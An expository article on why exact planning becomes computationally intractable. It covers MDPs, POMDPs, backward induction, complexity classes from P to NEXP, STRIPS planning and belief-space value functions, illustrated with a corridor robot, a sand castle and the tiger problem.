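# Why exact planning becomes intractable as horizons lengthen and the state is hidden

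## Planning problems and what it means for them to be hard

Planning, in computer science, means choosing actions now by working out their consequences many steps ahead. A courier does this when ordering the day's deliveries, and so does a doctor who picks a test before committing to a drug. Computational complexity theory measures how much time and memory the best possible algorithm for a problem needs. By this measure, seemingly small changes to a planning problem can make it enormously harder. An agent that sees the whole state of a modest world can plan quickly. If part of the state is hidden, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. If the task also runs forever, no algorithm can solve it.

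### A robot, a key and a door

The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent always sees the current state, and knowing the earlier history would not help it predict what happens next.

In a small example, a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A key is in cell 1, a locked door is in cell 4, and the robot starts in cell 2. It can go left or right. Each move works with probability 3/4; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. Entering cell 1 gives it the key. Reaching cell 4 with the key opens the door, gives the only reward, which is 1, and ends the run. A state records the robot's cell and whether it holds the key, so there are at most eight states.

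A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The best policy here is to move left until the key is in hand, then right. Assigning a value to a policy requires a convention about time. One convention fixes a horizon H, the number of steps over which reward counts. With H = 3, every policy has value 0 because the trip takes at least four moves. The other convention lets the run continue indefinitely and multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 four steps away is worth about 0.41.

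The value function gives the expected total future reward from each state under a policy, and the optimal value function, V, assumes the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to.

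We set the value of the robot standing in cell 4 with the key at 1. In cell 3 with the key, going right gives V = 0.8 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × V), which solves to V = 0.75. Each step further back multiplies the value by 0.75 again: 0.56 in cell 2 with the key, 0.42 in cell 1 with the key, and 0.32 at the start, in cell 2 without it. Having just picked up the key is therefore worth 0.42, and all of that value comes from the door three cells away. Having the key is a subgoal, an intermediate condition that the robot pursues because it leads to something else.

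With a finite horizon, the planner applies the same equation backwards from the last step. It computes every state's value with one step left, stores the results, uses them to compute the values with two steps left, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, requires one sum over next states for every combination of step, state and action. If there are at most K steps, K states and K actions, it takes on the order of K⁴ operations.

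Suppose the key is now hidden in cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability, and the robot has only a detector that points towards the key four times in five. The problem is now a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only signals that depend on the hidden state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the everyday example of deciding when to feed a baby, where the parent has to guess the baby's hunger from its fussiness and the time since the last feed.

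The robot can't see the state, so it keeps a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has done and seen. The belief starts at 50–50. By Bayes' rule, a first reading of "left" moves it to 80–20, and a second moves it to 94–6. If the second reading were "right" instead, the belief would return to 50–50. The belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation still applies. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number of histories that produce them grows quickly. With two actions and two possible readings at each step, twenty steps allow about a trillion histories.

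### How large is the input?

Complexity theory measures the time and memory a problem requires against the size of its input, and the input size of a planning problem depends on how the problem is written. An explicit description lists every state in a table, while a compact description gives variables and rules that imply the states. Adding thirty side doors to the corridor, each open or shut, adds thirty variables to the compact description but multiplies the number of states by about a billion. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table can therefore be impractically slow relative to the size of the compact description.

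The same problem arises when a planning horizon is written in binary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 60-digit binary numeral can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A planner that works through such a horizon one step at a time needs time exponential in the length of the numeral.

The theory deals mostly with decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. For planning, the usual problem is to decide whether some policy for a given MDP or POMDP earns an expected total reward of at least a given number v. This restriction loses little, because a fast algorithm for the decision problem could also be used to approximate the optimal value by testing successive values of v. Theorists measure an algorithm's running time by the number of steps it takes on the hardest input of each size n. If that number grows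 no faster than some fixed power of n, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the problem is considered feasible.

That convention is awkward at the extremes, since it counts a running time of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n as feasible and one of 2 to the power 0.000001n as infeasible. A problem that is hard in the worst case may also be easy in typical cases. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that current tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of problems that textbooks classify as intractable. A hardness theorem about planning rules out a fast method that works on every input, but there may still be one that works on the inputs someone cares about.

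### Reductions, and a corridor with many keys

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, rather than by reasoning directly about all possible algorithms. A reduction is a fast translation that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. If B had a fast algorithm, A would have one too, since one could translate the instance of A and solve the result. To show that planning is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into planning, rather than the reverse.

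Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a building with n rooms has a route, from a given starting room, that enters every room exactly once. This problem can be written as an MDP in which each room contains a key and the robot gets a reward of 1 if it holds all n keys within n − 1 moves. Some policy earns the reward exactly when such a route exists. The compact description of this MDP needs only a floor plan, the robot's room, and n yes-or-no variables for the keys, while the explicit table has n × 2ⁿ states. A planner that ran in polynomial time on compact descriptions would therefore also solve the route problem in polynomial time.

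Stored values help here, up to a point. In 1962, Richard Bellman showed that dynamic programming reduces the work for the travelling salesman problem, a closely related problem of finding the shortest tour of n cities, from about n! steps to about 2ⁿn². For 20 cities, this is a reduction from 2.4 billion billion steps to about 420 million. The method stores one number for each combination of current city and cities already visited, instead of examining each order of visits separately, but the table of stored numbers still doubles with every added city.

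A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. A complete problem is therefore as hard as any problem in its class, so classifying a planning problem mostly means finding the class for which it is complete. Five classes matter here. The planning problems in the right-hand column have finite horizons and explicit descriptions unless otherwise noted.

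| Class | What it contains | A complete planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | An MDP |
| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time check can confirm | An agent with no observations at all |
| PSPACE | Problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | A POMDP |
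| EXPTIME | Problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time | An MDP with a compact description and no short horizon |
| NEXP | Like NP, but with certificates of exponential length and an exponential-time check | A team with one shared reward, each member seeing only its own signals |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, established the entries for P, NP and PSPACE.

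### Which of these classes really differ?

Each class in the table contains the one above it. NP is contained in PSPACE because an algorithm can try every certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME because a machine with m bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ configurations, and it loops forever if it repeats one. The other two inclusions hold because an algorithm can ignore the certificate.

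It is much harder to determine whether the larger classes contain problems that the smaller ones do not. The main tool is the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. The proof uses a program D that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for a limited number of steps, and outputs the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can agree with D on every input, because the two differ on that program's own text. D itself needs only a little more time than the limit. With an exponential limit, this proves that EXPTIME contains problems outside P. NEXP contains EXPTIME, so P differs from NEXP as well.

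So in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, at least one class is strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Theorists widely believe that P differs from NP, and hence from PSPACE, but P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to show that every conceivable efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach to that.

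A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, had taken the other side in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), writing that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He was responding to a burst of AI-produced proofs that certain computations *cannot* go faster. One was a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself. Another was a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP proof the most important complexity result of the year so far, but he also judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it yields no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. The two disagree about when a proof will come, but neither doubts that it will show P ≠ NP.

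For planning with a hidden state, the more relevant question is whether P differs from PSPACE. A proof that P ≠ NP would settle it, but a proof that P = NP would leave it open. Direct attempts to separate P from PSPACE have not come close. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that any computation of t steps on a standard machine model needs only about the square root of t in memory, so some problems solvable in memory proportional to n require nearly n² steps. Separating P from PSPACE requires a lower bound above n^k for every fixed k. For machines that can toss coins, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) obtained a lower bound barely above n.

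The best general method of searching for certificates has not improved much either. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) reduced the exponent in the search time from t to t divided by the square root of log t, where t is the running time of the machine that guesses the certificate. For a million steps, ignoring constants, this divides the exponent by between four and five. The result advances a question that had been open for years, but the search still takes far more than polynomial time.

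### Four kinds of negative result

Negative results about planning differ in what it would take to overturn them.

A conditional time bound depends on an unproved assumption. For example, the PSPACE-completeness of POMDP planning rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from PSPACE. Such assumptions sometimes fail. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the refutation does not make the bounds that rested on the hypothesis false.

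A problem complete for EXPTIME has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. The abstract of *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* makes a similarly unconditional claim that optimal policies for systems with very succinct descriptions are "provably not computable" in time polynomial in the size of the input.

Undecidability is stronger still, because no algorithm can solve an undecidable problem correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Reductions from undecidable problems can show that other problems are undecidable, just as reductions from hard problems can show that others are hard.

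Lower bounds on simulator queries count how many times a planner must call a simulator, not how much computation it needs. The planner has no description of the world, only a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state and action the planner asks about. Suppose a door has a two-button keypad, and only one of the 2^H possible sequences of H presses opens it. A wrong sequence fails only at the end. With 30 presses, a planner that can only query the simulator needs over 500 million tries on average. More computing power would not reduce that number, and neither would a proof that P = NP, because the planner lacks information. The bound no longer applies if the planner has the keypad's wiring diagram.

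### Settling for less than the optimum

So far the planner has had to be exact. Dobson and colleagues define the usual relaxation, in which a planner with additive error ε may return any policy whose value is at least the optimal value minus ε. For the robot, whose optimal value at the start is 0.32, an error of 0.05 allows any policy worth at least 0.27. An error of 0.4 allows even a policy of never moving, so an additive guarantee has to be judged by comparing ε with the reward at stake. A relative guarantee instead requires the policy's value to be at least a fixed fraction of the optimal value.

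Accepting an approximate answer sometimes makes a hard problem easy. Finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link is NP-hard, yet a simple polynomial-time method never picks more than twice as many points as necessary. But Dobson and colleagues report that planning for POMDPs, in the general case, stays hard even when either kind of error is allowed.

Another compromise is to reuse old estimates instead of recomputing them. In a corridor of four cells, the robot can recompute the 0.42 from the door at any time. With a billion states, or with hidden ones, it may have to rely on cached values, which are stored estimates of how good a state or subgoal is, instead of looking ahead again. These estimates can become stale when the environment changes. Suppose someone opens an unlocked exit in cell 3 that also gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. From cell 2, the best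 plan is now a single move to the right, worth 0.75. A robot using its old values goes left for the key first and reaches the exit on its way back, after three successful moves instead of one. That policy is worth 0.42, which is 0.33 less than the best plan.

The loss is easy to work out here because the corridor is small enough to solve exactly. In a world too large for that, an agent may not be able to recompute the key's value from the final goal at each step. It is then harder to determine what the agent can store instead and how much it loses by relying on it.

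## Fully observed planning: easy from a table, hard from a compact description

Backward induction is dynamic programming for a finite horizon. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give a problem small enough to solve by hand. Someone on a beach wants a sand castle and can dig or build. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, since waves can destroy an unprotected castle. If building fails, an existing moat collapses half the time. A finished castle stays up.

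Suppose the only reward is 1 for a castle at the end. With no steps left, the value is 1 if the castle exists and 0 otherwise. With one step left, building is the only useful action, worth 0.25 on bare sand and 0.5 with a moat. With two steps left on bare sand, building is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44. Digging is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or about 0.38, so building is better. The planner records the higher value for each state and moves back another step.

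| Steps left | Bare sand | Moat | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1 |

With three steps left on bare sand, digging is worth 0.56 and building 0.58, so the best policy never digs. Digging twice and then building succeeds only 44% of the time. The planner computed this policy without comparing whole plans, because each row of the table depends only on the row above it.

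*Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes backward induction as three nested loops. For a general MDP with H steps, S states and A actions, the procedure takes about H × S² × A operations, because it computes H × S × A sums, each over S next states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion operations, which would take a laptop roughly a second. Backward induction doesn't need to list the 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 actions, because all the sequences that lead to the same state at the same step share one stored value.

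Doubling the horizon only doubles the work of backward induction, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the input contains the full table and the horizon is written in unary, with one mark per step. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* showed that this problem is also P-complete. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013, first presented in 1995) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that a fast parallel algorithm for MDPs would therefore give one for every problem in P, which researchers consider unlikely. Many processors can share the states within one step of backward induction, but the steps have to come one after another.

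This bottleneck comes from randomness. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* also showed that deterministic MDPs can be solved very fast in parallel. Without discounting, one method finds the best 100-step route between two states by trying every midpoint and joining two 50-step routes. Repeated halving takes about seven rounds for 100 steps and thirty for a billion. When moves are random, the two halves can't be solved independently and then joined, because the best way to spend the first 50 steps depends on the values of all the states they might lead to.

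If the run never ends and rewards are discounted, the planner can use linear programming, a method for optimising a quantity subject to linear constraints. It needs one variable for each state and one constraint for each pair of state and action, so the robot planner with 1,000 states and 10 actions would have 10,000 constraints. This also takes polynomial time, although Littman and colleagues reported that the algorithms with that guarantee were too slow for wide use.

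A poorly chosen algorithm can take exponential time even on these easy problems. Littman and colleagues describe a family of MDPs on which a simple method that corrects a policy one state at a time, in a fixed order, goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies, where N is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about 268 million policies, even though the first and last differ at only one state.

### A small table and a very long horizon

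Writing the horizon in binary changes the classification, because backward induction then takes time exponential in the length of the input. Nobody knew for three decades whether a much faster method existed, until Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that none does. They showed that, given an explicit MDP and a binary horizon, deciding whether a particular action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete.

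This is surprising because the planner only has to keep one number per state, but those numbers can become very long. A value may halve at every step, so after H steps it may need about H binary digits.

The proof by Balaji and colleagues uses these long numbers as memory. It encodes the memory of an arbitrary exponential-time computation in the digits of a few enormous integers, which a short program updates at each step by addition, subtraction and comparison. The proof then rewrites this program to use only additions and maxima, operations that the Bellman equation already performs. Choosing the best action takes a maximum, and a fair coin toss between two next states takes an average, which is a sum divided by two. Each variable of the program becomes a state of the MDP, and each round of backward induction runs the program once. Backward induction on a small table with a long enough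 horizon can therefore carry out any exponential-time computation.

The construction works for any discount factor, but only if the planner must find the exactly optimal action. If an approximate answer is enough and the discount factor is well below 1, the difficulty goes away. With a discount factor of 0.8, all the rewards after step 50 add up to less than a ten-thousandth of the largest single-step reward, so a planner facing a billion steps can ignore everything after step 50. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to log(H)*, proved that a near-optimal solution takes time proportional to the logarithm of the horizon and to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. For such MDPs, finding the exact best first action is hard only when the leading actions are almost tied, and choosing the wrong one then loses almost no reward.

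The result also concerns the first action, not the usual problem of deciding whether some policy earns at least a given reward. Balaji and colleagues left the exact complexity of that problem open.

### Sixty facts

Now suppose a world consists of 60 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 60 doors is open. It has 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. Storing one eight-byte number for each state would take about nine million terabytes. With 10 actions and 100 steps, the formula H × S² × A gives about 10³⁹ operations. If each action has only two possible outcomes, the planner can skip the impossible transitions, but it still needs about 2 × 10²¹ operations, which would take more than 70,000 years at a billion operations per second.

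The description of this world can still be short. In the notation that Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use for the sand castle, each action has one small decision tree per fact, which gives the probability that the fact will be true after the action. Sixty facts and ten actions need 600 trees. A computer can quickly use these trees to simulate a move or find the probability of any one transition, but it can't quickly visit every state.

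Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, classified the complexity of planning from compact descriptions. Deciding whether there is a plan that is likely enough to succeed is PSPACE-complete if plans may take only polynomially many steps, and EXPTIME-complete in general. Littman also showed that several popular notations can be translated into one another with at most polynomial growth in size, so these results do not depend on which of them is used.

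Polynomial memory is enough for the shorter horizon because the planner can compute the value of the starting state by recursion instead of filling in a table. For each action, it goes through the possible next states one at a time, computes each state's value with one fewer step left, and adds it to a running total. It stores only the branch it is exploring. For 60 facts and 100 steps, this means 100 levels, each holding a 60-bit state and a few numbers. The recursion is slow, however, because it may compute the value of the same state many times.

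A game played on a logical formula shows why the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE. The agent sets the first variable to true or false, a coin sets the second, the agent sets the third, and so on. The agent gets a reward if the formula comes out true. It can guarantee the reward only if there is a value for the first variable such that, for either value of the second, there is a value for the third, and so on, that makes the formula true. Deciding whether statements of this form hold is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The game takes only one step per variable, so planning can be hard even over a modest horizon if the description is compact.

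With an exponential horizon, the agent's actions and the coin flips can rewrite the same facts for exponentially many turns. The facts then serve as the memory of a computer that alternates between steps where some choice must work and steps where every choice must work. With polynomial memory, such computers can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. Exponential time is also enough for planning, because the planner could write out the exponentially large table and run backward induction on it.

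When the agent sees the whole state, finite-horizon MDP planning is PSPACE-complete only for compact descriptions with polynomial horizons. If the MDP is given as a table, planning over the same horizon is in P. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) calls PSPACE-complete problems "probably intractable" and EXPTIME-complete ones "provably intractable".

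Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk found that considering only plans small enough to write down helps less than one might expect. For compact descriptions, finding a small plan with loops is still PSPACE-complete. Finding a small plan without loops is complete for NP^PP, a class in which even checking a guessed plan requires a hard calculation of its probability of success. For explicit tables, the restriction makes the problem harder, moving it from P-complete to NP-complete. An unrestricted planner can choose the best action separately for each state and step, but a small plan has to use the same instruction in many situations, so improving it for one may make it worse for another.

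### Long plans without any chance

Planning from a compact description is hard even when the result of every action is certain. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied STRIPS, a simple language for such descriptions. A problem lists a set of facts, which of them are true at the start, and which must be true or false at the end. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, facts that it makes true or false. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

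One half of the proof uses the midpoint trick again. If a plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of facts, because any longer plan visits some state twice and the planner can cut out the loop. The planner tries every state as a possible midpoint, then checks each half the same way. This requires only about n levels of recursion, each storing a few states. For 60 facts, that is some thousands of bits, whereas a table of states would have about 10¹⁸ entries. But the planner has to try so many combinations of midpoints that the search is far slower than one that uses the table.

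For the other half, Bylander turned a computer with limited memory into a planning problem. Some facts record the symbol in each memory cell, and others record the machine's internal state and the cell it is reading. Three actions carry out each possible operation of the machine. A plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The planner has no real choices to make, since the plan is a record of the machine's run. It is hard to tell whether the plan exists because it may be hard to tell what the machine will eventually do.

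A plan of this kind can be extraordinarily long. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, give a simple example that uses n facts as the digits of a binary counter. There are n actions. Action i requires fact i to be false and all lower-numbered facts to be true. It makes fact i true and the lower-numbered facts false, which adds 1 to the counter. With three facts, all false at the start and all true in the goal, the only plan is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. With n facts, the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 60 facts, an agent taking a million actions a second would need more than 36,000 years.

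But the counter is easy to plan for, because exactly one action applies in every state except the last. The plan for n facts also has a short description, since it consists of the plan for n − 1 facts, then action n, then the plan for n − 1 facts again. Bäckström and Jonsson show that not every long plan has such a short description. A huge state space also does not necessarily make planning difficult. With 60 facts, 10 deterministic actions and a limit of three steps, there are only 1,000 sequences to try.

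A long horizon makes planning hard when the state space is also too large to list. With a table, each extra step requires one more pass over the same states. The exception found by Balaji and colleagues arises only when one measures the work against the number of digits in the horizon and requires an exact answer. Without a table, each extra step can multiply the number of possible futures. Backward induction is fast because it merges these futures using stored values, but here the planner has nowhere to store them.

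Restrictions that keep plans short make planning easier, but it can still be hard. Bylander considered actions that can make facts true but never false. Every useful action then adds at least one fact, so with n facts, no plan needs more than n actions. This makes the problem NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. It remains hard because making one fact true may block an action that the planner needs later.

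Planning takes polynomial time if each action changes a single fact and requires only that certain facts be true, because the planner can make facts true first and remove the unwanted ones afterwards. A slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks meets these conditions, and the planner can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest way to rearrange the blocks is still NP-hard.

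Such restrictions leave out much of what a useful planner has to represent. Bylander did not consider the results encouraging for general-purpose planning, but also cited an analysis showing that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are drawn at random.

The complexity of even some very restricted cases is unsettled. If every action has one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, but Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that nobody knows whether it is in NP. It would be in NP if every solvable problem of this kind had a plan of polynomial length. They have been looking for evidence by running a logic solver on small instances.

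## Finite-horizon planning with a hidden state

Planning over a finite horizon is easy for an MDP in table form because backward induction stores only one value for each state and step. An agent that can't see the state can't look those values up. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proved that planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even if the input lists every state in a table.

The proof relies on a variant of the formula game used to show that fully observed planning is hard when the problem is described compactly. When the agent sees everything, the state must record the value of every variable. With 60 variables, that requires about 10¹⁸ states, whereas fewer than 50,000 are enough when the state is hidden.

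### A game with a hidden clause

The formula consists of clauses such as (x or y), and it is true if every clause is true. In front of the clauses, each variable in turn has a quantifier, either "there is" (some value must make the rest true) or "for all" (the rest must be true for every value). The agent chooses values for the "there is" variables, while coin flips that the agent can see set the "for all" variables.

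Before the first move, one clause is chosen at random, and the agent never learns which. The state consists of this clause, the next variable to set, whether the values so far have made the clause true, and the latest coin result. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 otherwise. With 60 variables and 200 clauses, there are about 48,800 states.

The state does not record the earlier values. The agent has to remember them, because its best choice for one variable may depend on a coin flip ten moves earlier. To be sure of the reward, it also has to make every clause true, since any of them could be the hidden one.

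One example is the formula "for all x there is a y" with the clauses (x or y) and (not x or not y). The coin sets x first. If x is true, the first clause is true and the second requires y to be false. If x is false, the second clause is true and the first requires y to be true. The formula is therefore true, and the agent is certain to get the reward by setting y to the opposite of x, whichever clause chance picked.

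Swapping the quantifiers gives a formula that begins "there is a y such that for all x", so the agent has to set y before it sees x. If it makes y true, the first clause is true however the coin lands, but the second is true only if x is false. The chance of success is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Making y false reverses the roles of the clauses and gives the same chance. No policy does better than 3/4, and the formula is false.

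An agent that could see the hidden clause would win this second game every time by making y true for the first clause and false for the second. Its wins would therefore give no information about the formula, and the planning problem would be an ordinary MDP with a small table.

The same reasoning works for any formula of this kind. If the formula is true, the agent can respond to every sequence of coin tosses in a way that makes all the clauses true, so its reward is certain. If the formula is false, under any policy some sequence of tosses leaves some clause false, and that clause may be the one picked at random, so the expected reward is below 1. An algorithm that could decide whether some policy earns an expected reward of 1 would therefore decide whether the formula is true, which is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

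### Enough memory, but not enough time

POMDP planning is also in PSPACE if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the table. The planner can use the same recursion as for an MDP with a compact description, storing only the history it is exploring, except that after each action it branches on observations instead of next states.

This saves memory but takes much more time. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes two algorithms for a related problem, in which the planner has several candidate models of the world and looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. The memory-saving algorithm is "unfeasibly slow in practice". The faster one can need exponential memory, and the longest horizon it solved in the experiments was seven steps.

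Uncertainty about the model alone can make planning hard. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete even if the agent always sees the full state and is unsure only which of several MDPs it is in.

Planning is easier, in terms of complexity class, if the agent observes nothing. Its policy is then a fixed list of H actions, because it gets no new information as it acts. This list is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP. Checking it means updating the probabilities of the hidden states step by step, which takes about 100 million operations for 1,000 states and 100 steps. The problem is NP-complete because the formula game is still hard without coins. The agent sets every variable without seeing the hidden clause, and it can be sure of the reward only if some assignment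 makes all the clauses true.

An agent that receives no observations usually collects less reward than one that does, but its planner has fewer policies to consider. When each step can produce one of two observations, a policy may need a different continuation after every observation sequence, so thirty steps can require about a billion branches. This count does not rule out a shorter description of the same policy.

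This argument works only if the tosses happen during the run. Bovy and colleagues list POMDPs with deterministic moves and deterministic observations as NP-complete. In such a POMDP, the only uncertainty is the starting state. Under a given policy, each starting state leads to a single sequence of observations, so the policy needs no more branches than there are states and fits in a short certificate. Dobson and colleagues note that deterministic observations alone do not make the problem easier.

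### A value function made of flat pieces

The reduction shows that some POMDPs are hard for every algorithm if P differs from PSPACE. The difficulty is also visible in what dynamic programming over beliefs has to store.

Kaelbling et al. (1998) use an example in which an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which gives a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind one of the doors at random.

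Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step remaining, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110b, opening the right door is worth 110b − 100, and listening is worth −1. Each value is a straight line in b, and the optimal value at each b is the highest of the three. The agent should therefore open the left door if b is below 0.1, open the right door if b is above 0.9, and listen in between.

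For longer horizons, a straight line corresponds to a policy tree. The tree specifies a first action and then, for each possible observation, a smaller tree to follow. If α_p(s) is the expected reward from following tree p when the true state is s, then the value of the tree at belief b is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief. The optimal value with t steps left is

$$V_t(b) = \max_{p} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$$

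where p ranges over all trees of depth t. With two hidden states, the graph of V consists of straight segments. With three, it consists of flat facets that form a bowl, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits this result to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. It means that a planner can represent the value of infinitely many beliefs exactly, using a finite list of vectors.

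The list can be very long, however. To build a tree with one more step, the planner chooses one of A actions and then one of the existing trees for each of O observations. Before it discards any, the number of trees N follows the rule

$$N(t+1) = A \times N(t)^{O}$$

The tiger problem has three actions and two observations. The table compares the number of trees with the number of histories, from a single starting belief, after which an agent might have to choose an action.

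| Steps | Policy trees | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 43 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 259 |
| 5 | about 618 trillion | 1,555 |

For ten steps, there are about 12 million histories, but the number of trees has 489 digits. The number of trees is doubly exponential in the horizon because the exponent grows exponentially. A planner that knows its starting belief can go through the histories instead of the trees, although the number of histories is still exponential in the horizon.

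Most trees are not the best for any belief about the state, so the planner can delete them. In the tiger problem with two steps left, only five of the 27 trees remain, and all five begin by listening. Opening a door first would reset the tiger's position at random, so the agent could do no better on its last step than listen.

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011, first published in 2006) report in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* that, with good pruning, the number of surviving pieces often seems to grow exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. But testing whether to keep a single tree requires solving a linear program with one variable per state.

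Finding the surviving trees can be hard even when the list of them is short. Kaelbling et al. point out that NP would equal RP if an algorithm could always find them in time polynomial in the size of the problem and of the lists before and after the step. RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly with a limited chance of missing a "yes", and few theorists expect it to contain all of NP.

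The tiger problem is manageable. When Kaelbling et al. added a discount factor, the structure of the solution stopped changing once the horizon reached 56 steps. Starting from a 50–50 belief, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, it should wait for a difference of five.

### The curse of history and the curse of dimensionality

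Pineau and colleagues distinguish two reasons why POMDP planning requires so much computation. The "curse of history" is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, even in the tiger problem, which has only two hidden states. The "curse of dimensionality" is that a belief over n states is a point in a space with n − 1 dimensions, so the number of sample points needed to cover this space grows exponentially with n.

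Suppose a planner rounds every probability to the nearest hundredth. There are then 101 possible beliefs over two hidden states, 5,151 over three, and more than four trillion over ten.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives the running times of two planning methods. Enumerating all histories takes time on the order of (OA)^H, where O is the number of observations, A is the number of actions and H is the horizon. Planning over a grid of beliefs takes time on the order of (poly(H)/ε)^S, where poly(H) is a polynomial in H, ε is the permitted error and S is the number of states. The grid is practical for long horizons if there are few states, and enumeration is practical for many states if the horizon is short, but neither method is fast when both H and S are large.

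Tracking a belief is much easier than planning with it. According to Pineau and colleagues, robots could update beliefs over a million states in real time by 1999, but computing exactly optimal policies seemed infeasible for more than a few dozen states.

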